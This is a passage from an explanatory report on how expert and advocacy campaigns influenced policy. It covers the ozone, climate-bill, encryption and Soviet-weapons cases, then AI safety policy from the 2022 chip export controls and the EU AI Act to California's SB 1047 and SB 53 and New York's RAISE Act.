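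The companies were supposed to bring Republican votes, but the party was moving right, and conservative "Tea Party" activists were attacking anyone who compromised. Even John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, backed away. When campaigners asked the White House for more help, Obama's chief of staff reportedly told them to get some Republican support.

Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, defended the alliance in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He says USCAP was the main reason the climate bill passed the House, and that campaigners did try to recruit unions, veterans and churches but had little success. He also blames Obama for putting health care first. Skocpol replies that the climate bill moved faster than the health bill in 2009 and Obama worked for votes on it first.

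Michael Grunwald raised a more serious objection in Time. He found no evidence in Skocpol's report that HCAN had changed any votes, and Skocpol's own interviewees in Washington dismissed its efforts. He argued that health reform passed through backroom deals because all 60 Democratic senators could be bought or persuaded, whereas several from coal and oil states would never vote for a carbon cap. In Grist, David Roberts accepted Skocpol's account of the Republican shift but doubted her proposed remedy. Karpf, who was on the Sierra Club's board at the time, thinks the criticism fits some well-funded groups but not the whole movement.

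Skocpol explains why the alliance failed more convincingly than what would have worked. A grassroots network might have kept some Democrats from giving up, but it's hard to see how it would have produced 60 votes in the Senate. Without the alliance's campaign, the bill probably wouldn't have passed the House. But Skocpol thinks the campaign also strengthened its opponents. If so, it may have left the cause worse off than if nobody had tried.

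### Encryption in the 1990s

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held keys that let police listen in with a court order. The arrangement was called key escrow. Companies needed a special licence to export strong encryption, and the administration offered easier exports to those that used the chip.

AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the Clipper chip, an encryption chip to which the government held keys. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency, which had designed the system, gave him hardware to experiment with and agreed that he could publish his findings. He discovered that people could use the chip's strong encryption while making the government's keys useless. His managers defended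 his right to publish, although AT&T had a product to sell. When *The New York Times* reported the flaw in June 1994, NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design goal and that nobody had to use it.

The discovery embarrassed the government but didn't end its policy. In 1996 the administration offered to let companies export stronger encryption products if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to get the key. The same year, a National Research Council committee that included former senior intelligence and law enforcement officials advised against pushing such systems before anyone had enough experience with them. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, warned that key recovery on the scale the government wanted would be expensive and would create new security risks. In 1999 the administration announced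 that it would lift most of its export limits.

Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* considers four explanations for the failure of key escrow: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, lawsuits, a lack of support in Congress, and companies' fear of losing foreign customers. They conclude that the companies' argument was decisive. Their new evidence comes from about a dozen interviews, and they acknowledge that former officials may have kept secrets or defended their own records.

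It is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to Congress and how much to the companies, because lawmakers had good reason to listen to a growing industry. A bill to protect strong encryption had impressive support in the late 1990s, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015), but it never became law. In Inside Sources' *The Battle Over Encryption Backdoors Started in the 90s* (2015), Danielle Kehl, who co-wrote a New America history of the dispute, credits an alliance of privacy activists, technical experts, business leaders and politicians from both parties.

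The government would probably have lost even without the experts, though perhaps later. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, had already spread around the world, and foreign customers did not want to buy products that American agencies could unlock. The experts added a security argument to the companies' argument about sales. They did this cheaply, since Blaze's employer paid his salary and the government paid for the National Research Council's study.

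The alliance between privacy advocates and technology companies in the 1990s encryption campaign lasted only while its members wanted the same thing. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, warned privacy advocates in a keynote that they can't simply repeat that campaign. Many technology companies have since built their businesses on collecting personal data, so they are less dependable allies on privacy than they were on encryption. A safety group that works with an AI company on one bill should likewise expect the company's support to last only while their interests align.

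### Soviet nuclear weapons

When hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, it became unclear who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev soon afterwards and left worried. That autumn Nunn and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, proposed spending up to $1 billion from the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November because members of Congress feared that voters would resent sending money abroad during a recession.

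The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had spent years supporting research on how to avoid nuclear war, as well as seminars where members of Congress from both parties met specialists on the Soviet Union. It also paid for a Harvard study, led by the physicist Ashton Carter, of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 19 November Carter, Carnegie's president David Hamburg and two other experts met Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter briefed a larger group of senators two days later. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller plan, which let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons.

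The sequence is unusually good evidence of influence, because Nunn's first plan had failed earlier the same month. The second, which had a smaller budget and focused more narrowly on weapons, succeeded after the experts' briefings. But Lugar's support also helped, and the Soviet Union was rapidly collapsing. Nunn already wanted to act, so Congress might well have approved some help that winter without Carnegie. The experts probably brought the programme forward and improved its design. Carter and William Perry, another expert at the meeting, later ran the programme at the Pentagon, and it helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they had inherited.

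A small research budget could lead to such a large public one because the government already had the money, and the researchers only had to show officials a good use for some of it. No American industry stood to lose, and the senators who took up the idea were senior enough to get it passed.

Donors sometimes measure what a grant achieved by dividing the public money by the cost of the research. This credits the research with the whole programme. Suppose the research cost $1 million and raised the chance of a $400 million programme from 60% to 80% (only the $400 million is a real figure). The research then added $80 million in expected public spending (20% of $400 million), which would still be an excellent return but is a fifth of what the simple division implies.

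### What the successes had in common

| | Ozone | Climate bill | Encryption | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Mostly governments | Foundations and rich donors | Employers, government and civil-liberties groups | Carnegie Corporation |
| What experts supplied | A theory and joint assessments | A detailed permit system | A flaw in the chip and reports on key recovery | A study of the danger and a plan |
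| Main opponents | Chemical companies, until 1986 | Coal and oil interests, conservative activists | Police and intelligence agencies | Critics of foreign aid |
| What opened the window | The Antarctic hole and expected US rules | The 2008 election | Growth of the internet | The 1991 coup attempt |
| Likely result without the campaign | A later and weaker agreement | No bill through the House | The same, perhaps later | Some aid, less well designed |

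In each of the three successes, powerful companies either gained from what the experts wanted or had little to lose. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, software companies wanted foreign customers, and hardly any American business cared how the Soviet Union stored its warheads. The climate bill would have imposed large costs on coal companies and the states that depended on them.

The successful campaigns also asked for things governments could do without a long fight in Congress. Reagan's officials negotiated the ozone treaty, and the Senate then approved it unanimously. Clinton could relax export rules without a new law, and the Nunn–Lugar programme used money that Congress had already given the Pentagon. The climate campaign, by contrast, needed the Senate to approve a new system for the whole economy, and 41 senators could block it.

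All three successes had support from both parties, while the climate campaign lost its Republican support halfway through. Bipartisan support isn't always necessary, since health reform passed the Senate without any Republican votes. But that required 60 Democratic senators who could all accept the bill, and a party rarely holds that many seats.

Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the three successes had all of them and the failure had none. But the cases give safety groups some reason to prefer requests that cost companies little and fit existing law. A group that relies on a company's support could also ask whether the company will publicly disagree with its trade association, which would help show whether the company is hedging.

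### Why famous successes mislead

The ozone treaty, the 2012 internet blackout and the crypto industry's campaign spending are favourite examples in AI policy, and people remember them because they worked. Expert campaigns that fail usually attract less attention, even when the experts are eminent. After 1945, many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy, but the negotiations at the United Nations produced no agreement. In Baumgartner and colleagues' much less selective sample of lobbying fights, policy usually stayed the same.

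Studying only successes can make a useless tactic look effective. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 of 100 expert campaigns succeed, and that 70% of both the successes and the failures have corporate allies. Someone who reads only about the successes will find allies in 14 of the 20 and may conclude that allies are the key to winning. Few people write books about failed campaigns, so this reader may never learn that 56 of the 80 failures also had allies, which would show that allies made no difference.

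The climate campaigners made this kind of mistake. According to Skocpol, they modelled their strategy on the 1990 acid rain law, which environmentalists had won by working with business and a Republican president. The health reformers had no famous victory to copy, so they studied why Bill Clinton's health plan had failed in 1994.

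## How did AI safety research reach governments between 2017 and 2024?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers agreed on 23 principles. One was that rival developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), FLI calls the list one of the earliest and most influential of its kind. The principles were not binding, but California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

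Over the next seven years, people and ideas from the same small field helped shape American controls on chip exports, the EU's AI Act, an international summit and a presidential order. The experts did most to determine what governments controlled and where they set the limits. Rivalry with China and the release of ChatGPT did more than the experts did to make governments want to act.

The grades below are rough judgments of the experts' contribution, based on whether the adopted text matches their proposals, whether participants credit them, and whether they made their case before other events pushed governments the same way.

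| Decision | Match with experts' proposals | Participants' testimony | Timing | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | Fair | Strong | Before ChatGPT, but after Trump's first controls | Rivalry with China |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, December 2023 | Fair | Weak | First proposals before ChatGPT, main duties after | ChatGPT |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Good on language, but no duties | Weak | After ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
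| US executive order, October 2023 | Good on the computing threshold | Weak | After ChatGPT | ChatGPT |

### From a grant to the chip controls

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first head, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET planned to brief policymakers and prepare people for key policy jobs. Funders call this field-building, which means paying for people and institutions rather than for a particular proposal. CSET later reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, by which time it had over 50 staff and 120 reports.

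Some of the research was about computer chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the machinery. CSET recommended in *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* that the three countries stop those sales together. It recommended narrower controls on the chips themselves, aimed at uses that threatened international security or human rights.

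By 2021 four CSET researchers, Matheny, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, were working in Biden's White House. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the team was told during the presidential transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. They extended the plan to AI chips, and Biden approved it by early 2022.

The Commerce Department announced the rules on 7 October, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The equipment controls were close to CSET's proposal, except that the United States imposed them before Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join, which they did the following January. CSET had warned that acting alone could send Chinese buyers to foreign suppliers. The chip controls went further than CSET had recommended, because they covered buyers throughout China.

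The testimony is stronger evidence than the match in the text. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential bodies outside government on this question. Matheny also sat on the commission, which recommended export controls to Congress in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls that he and others had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, and that getting the government to act was the slow part. Participants tend to overrate their own influence, but a former Commerce official also said Chhabra knew exactly what he wanted from his first day.

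The controls came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain them. Concern about China explains much of the decision. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and to China's leading chipmaker. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan, which made Biden's officials keener to act quickly. Some tightening of the equipment rules was likely whoever worked in the White House.

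The focus on AI chips owes more to the researchers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, traces the idea of computing hardware as a chokepoint to people working on AI alignment. Buchanan, who defends them, similarly says his group arrived convinced that computing power was central to AI, when few others in government cared. Without CSET and its former staff, the United States would probably still have restricted AI chips, but perhaps only after ChatGPT had made their value obvious.

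This success differs from the ozone, encryption and Soviet weapons cases because powerful companies had a lot to lose. Nvidia got 21% of its revenue from China in 2022. But the Commerce Department acted under a 2018 law, so opponents had no new bill to block, and the breadth of the rules surprised Nvidia. According to a former senior Commerce official, Nvidia's lobbyists then damaged their own case by opposing any limit instead of arguing about where to set it.

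It is unclear whether the controls reduced the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that Washington was too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Three years later, former staff of the think tank it funded helped write a policy that national security adviser Jake Sullivan said aimed for "as large of a lead as possible". A lead could give American developers time to be careful, but it could also persuade China to race harder. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls made sense without assuming anything about very powerful AI. That probably helped them pass, but it also meant officials could support them without caring about safety.

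The controls have also been less durable than they seemed. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while most AI would face few or none. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because the same model could be used both to screen applicants and to write computer viruses. The Future of Life Institute proposed amendments to cover such models in May 2022. That October, ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, argued in *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) for binding duties on the models' developers.

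Members of the European Parliament were debating how to regulate general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. ChatGPT wasn't released until that November, so it can't have prompted the debate. In December the member states agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI, but they left the difficult details for the Commission to settle later. The group's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributes this postponement to a lobbying offensive by large technology companies.

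ChatGPT made postponement much harder to defend. In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June the Parliament had settled on lighter duties for "foundation models", which developers can adapt to many tasks.

The companies had far better access than their critics. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI for 2023, up to October. Two-thirds were with companies or trade associations, and about a tenth were with civil society. The imbalance was greater among senior Commission officials, who held 84 of 97 meetings with industry. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, a legislative subsidy that a small nonprofit would struggle to match. Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts. These figures don't show what changed anyone's mind,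 and Corporate Europe Observatory wants tighter limits on company lobbying.

The companies most needed support from governments with a say in the outcome, and France and Germany provided it. President Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French start-up Mistral, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In Germany, the founder of the AI company Aleph Alpha met the whole cabinet at its summer retreat, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). By November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

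The two sides reached a deal in December. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) had set out in July what the institute wanted from the final talks, so readers can compare those requests with the law.

| FLI's request | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Put the duties in the law itself instead of leaving them for later | Does so |
| Apply the same duties to all general-purpose AI | Creates two tiers, with the main safety duties only for models that pose "systemic risk" |
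| Have outside bodies assess these systems | Lets developers evaluate their own models |
| Make developers check who their customers are and what they do | Doesn't require it |
| Create a new EU agency, the AI Office | Sets up an AI Office inside the Commission |

Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that the French, German and Italian front had largely succeeded seems too strong. Companies had worked to prevent outside assessment, and its loss was a real defeat. But the law still requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents, much the same rule that the invented researcher wants from Congress. It also includes a version of the special tier for the most advanced models that Google had asked negotiators to reject.

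The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The paper argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, qualifies because of its capabilities, even though its training used only about a tenth of the threshold.

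FLI deserves only part of the credit for these rules. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla, neither of which belongs to the AI safety movement, made a similar demand in *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk, Should Not Be Excluded*. The early advocates helped get general-purpose AI into the negotiations, and ChatGPT then gave politicians a reason to regulate it properly. The Act would probably have kept the vague clause of December 2022 if ChatGPT had not appeared. Without the advocates, negotiators would have faced the same public alarm with fewer drafts to work from, and France and Germany might have found it easier to keep foundation models out.

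### Bletchley

Britain arranged its summit in less than six months. In late May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Days later all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, had organised the statement. Sunak announced the summit in June.

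On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also backed an international scientific report on AI risks, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went on to lead. The declaration was close to what safety researchers had been saying for years, but it created no new legal duties for governments or companies.

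The experts' influence here is hard to separate from that of the companies, whose chief executives gave Sunak much the same message and had better access to him. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI after Brexit, and he might never have considered an AI summit worthwhile without the release of ChatGPT.

The release of ChatGPT doesn't fully explain why the 2023 meeting was about safety. By the Paris summit of February 2025, AI was more capable and far more widely used, yet the hosts had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the title. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone mentions new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons. The safety experts were still around in 2025, but much of the interest the 2023 host had shown in their work was gone.

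### The executive order and its threshold

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Its strictest provision used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on the training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests.

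Developers can estimate the operations before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but below the one in Biden's order, which no known model had reached when he signed it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the EU's threshold, unlike the American one, mattered immediately. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would cover a model like ESM3.

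The choice of computing power as the yardstick came from research. Buchanan dates his conviction to the "scaling laws" of 2018 to 2020, findings that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power. He considers the strongest of these to be a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had already used the order's figure of 10^26 operations as an example in a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. The order does not explain why it uses that figure. The match suggests that officials may have drawn on the paper, but they could also have reached the same round number by looking for a threshold just above the largest existing models.

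ChatGPT better explains why Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in 2023 than expert influence does. The experts influenced the order's contents, because they had a measure ready that officials could write into a rule and several of the people who understood it already worked in the White House.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty lost its legal basis, and a rule the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to require regular reports never took effect. On 23 January, Trump told agencies to review their other actions under the order. Some of these lasted, including the testing institute, which continued under a new name. Trump could end the reporting duty without a vote in Congress because Biden had created it by executive order. The EU's duties are set by statute, which makes them harder to undo.

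### Did donors and companies set the agenda?

Critics argue that philanthropic money drew governments towards speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. Some add that this suited AI companies. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 groups, including trade unions and human rights organisations, complained to Sunak that it had shut out the people AI affected most.

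Bletchley is good evidence for this view, since its guest list and subject were narrow. A later episode in Brussels also supports it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, point out that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI weakened its human rights protections until they were optional. Under the finished code, developers of the most advanced models are still expected to assess whether people could lose control of them or use them to make weapons. The safety provisions therefore survived better than the human rights ones. But companies and governments may have wanted to drop the human rights duties anyway, in which case the safety agenda didn't displace them.

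Critics can also point out that Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it worried regulating AI could be premature and harmful, and that it thought CSET shared its caution. Technology companies would have welcomed this view.

The criticism that attention narrowed to one kind of danger applies more to the summit than to the laws. Most of the AI Act deals with present uses such as hiring, policing and credit, and Biden's order had long sections on civil rights, privacy and workers. FLI and digital rights groups were on the same side in the 2022 letter on general-purpose AI. Politicians have limited time, so attention to one danger can still crowd out another, but nobody has measured how much this happened.

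Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of industry capture, in which companies bend the rules or the debate towards their own interests. They listed 27 ways of doing this, from lobbying to funding research, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Reuters published 75 of these around the time of three AI summits, including Bletchley. The researchers had already collected the other 25 because they were about capture. They found 249 instances in total, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing laws.

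The count of 249 depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 they had none in common, and they settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked set and 3% of the Reuters set. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs, so the study is better used as a catalogue of tactics.

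The study also gives little support to the idea that companies won by promoting fears of catastrophe. The most common justifications it found were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape and that the national interest requires light regulation. Safety groups were arguing against the first two in Brussels. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The main worries it reports were a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals over others. Only the last resembles the complaint about a narrowed agenda. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence.

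Some defenders of regulation reply that an industry can itself complain of regulatory capture to block rules it dislikes, as *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes. This does happen, but it doesn't answer the criticism from Corporate Europe Observatory or from Birhane and colleagues, because they want more regulation of AI companies.

A fairer test is to compare what companies said about risk with what they lobbied for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement on extinction the same month he said his company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the threat. Companies endorsed the safety agenda at summits, where doing so required little of them, but several fought it when it meant independent checks on their models.

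## Why did some AI safety bills pass and others fail?

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed another by the same author. The first bill would have barred companies from releasing dangerous models, while the second mainly requires them to publish how they handle the risks. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that focus on disclosure, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable, though in 2025 it twice refused to override state AI laws.

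### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut it down, and assess its risks before release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The text of *SB 1047* also prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon, and required annual independent audits from 2026. Companies that ran large computer clusters would have had to check who their customers were, according to the committee's analysis of SB 1047.

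Three nonprofits sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). In California, a sponsor is an outside group that often proposes a bill, helps draft it and recruits supporters, which saves the legislator a lot of work.

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* noted that the two most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported SB 1047. But Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued publicly that the bill would harm academic research and developers who share their models openly. Newsom could therefore find eminent experts on either side.

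OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House whose district is in San Francisco. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on more evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

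The law Newsom signed in 2025 is hard to reconcile with his first objection, because it also applies only to models above a computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He probably objected more to what SB 1047 required of companies than to which companies it covered.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on a "deep pocketed tech industry". She could be right, but Newsom noted early in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor whose state depends on an industry for jobs and taxes has reason to listen to it even if it spends nothing on lobbying.

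### What SB 53 gave up

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most powerful models. Its three leaders were Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their final report, published in June 2025, called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

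Wiener already had a modest bill under way, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The state Senate had passed it 37–0. In July he added safety duties based on the report, and the Senate passed the final version 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

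| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, along with the ability to shut a model down | Developer must publish a plan and follow it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
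| Oversight | A new state board | The existing emergency services office and attorney general |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |

Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Legislators weakened even SB 53 between July and September 2025, and the committee's September analysis says they did so to address opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

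The least noticed concession may matter most to the hypothetical researcher who wants developers to report serious accidents. The July draft required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final version requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the thieves might have had the model for months. Another change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

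The committee had added the audits in July to carry out the expert report's advice on outside assessment. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar still welcomed the law, but the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes them as saying it "moves us towards" their principles, which is fairly guarded praise. The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill, but it didn't save outside assessment, the recommendation that companies disliked most. The same thing happened to outside assessment in the EU's AI Act.

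Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53 before Newsom signed it, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Afterwards, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI praised part of it, but companies risk very little by praising a law that has already passed. Some of the industry's biggest names had spent millions on a last-minute campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

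### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored the bill. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

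Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the RAISE Act until December. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it, which gives the governor a lot of control over the text. Hochul reportedly wanted to replace almost all of the act with California's wording. In the final deal, the sponsors gave up the ban on risky releases, accepted California's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The duties begin in January 2027.

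Both chambers had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But New York legislators rarely override a governor, so Hochul could still insist on changes. The sponsors could have refused the changes and dared her to veto a popular bill, at the risk of ending up with no law.

### The opponents' case and OpenAI's subpoenas

Opponents argue that nobody yet knows enough about catastrophic AI risk to write good rules. A legislature that requires specific tests may lock in tests that measure the wrong thing, while the cost of compliance slows useful research. Supporters reply that by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late to act. Disclosure laws partly address the opponents' concern, because they let developers choose their own tests and give regulators more evidence for later rules.

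Opponents worried more about liability. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and its developer can't control what they do with it. Critics of SB 1047 feared that companies would stop releasing such models rather than risk being sued. Some claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this misinformation because the criminal penalty was for lying to the state. Legislators removed the penalty anyway.

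Many companies also say that fifty sets of state rules would be unworkable, and Anthropic, which supported SB 53, prefers a federal standard. Differing state rules are a real problem for AI law in general but a smaller one for these safety laws, because New York copied much of California's. A developer can meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger.

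OpenAI's subpoenas were a more aggressive tactic. In August 2025, while Encode was working on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the group's general counsel. Calvin said OpenAI demanded the private messages he had exchanged about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute.

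OpenAI said the subpoenas were an ordinary part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing over its plan to become a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53.

This explains the questions about money, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute millions of dollars. It is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it "doesn't seem great". The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but a group has to pay a lawyer to answer one, and even modest legal fees could use up a good share of a lobbying budget as small as Encode's.

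### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there.

Attaching the ban to a budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But Senate rules limit these bills to taxes and spending, so Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

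Most of the ban's opponents had never worked on catastrophic risk. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors sent their own. Common Sense Media and parents' groups wanted states to be able to protect children from harmful chatbots. Actors and musicians wanted to keep laws, such as Tennessee's, against AI copies of their voices. Unions and conservative populists like Steve Bannon also opposed the ban.

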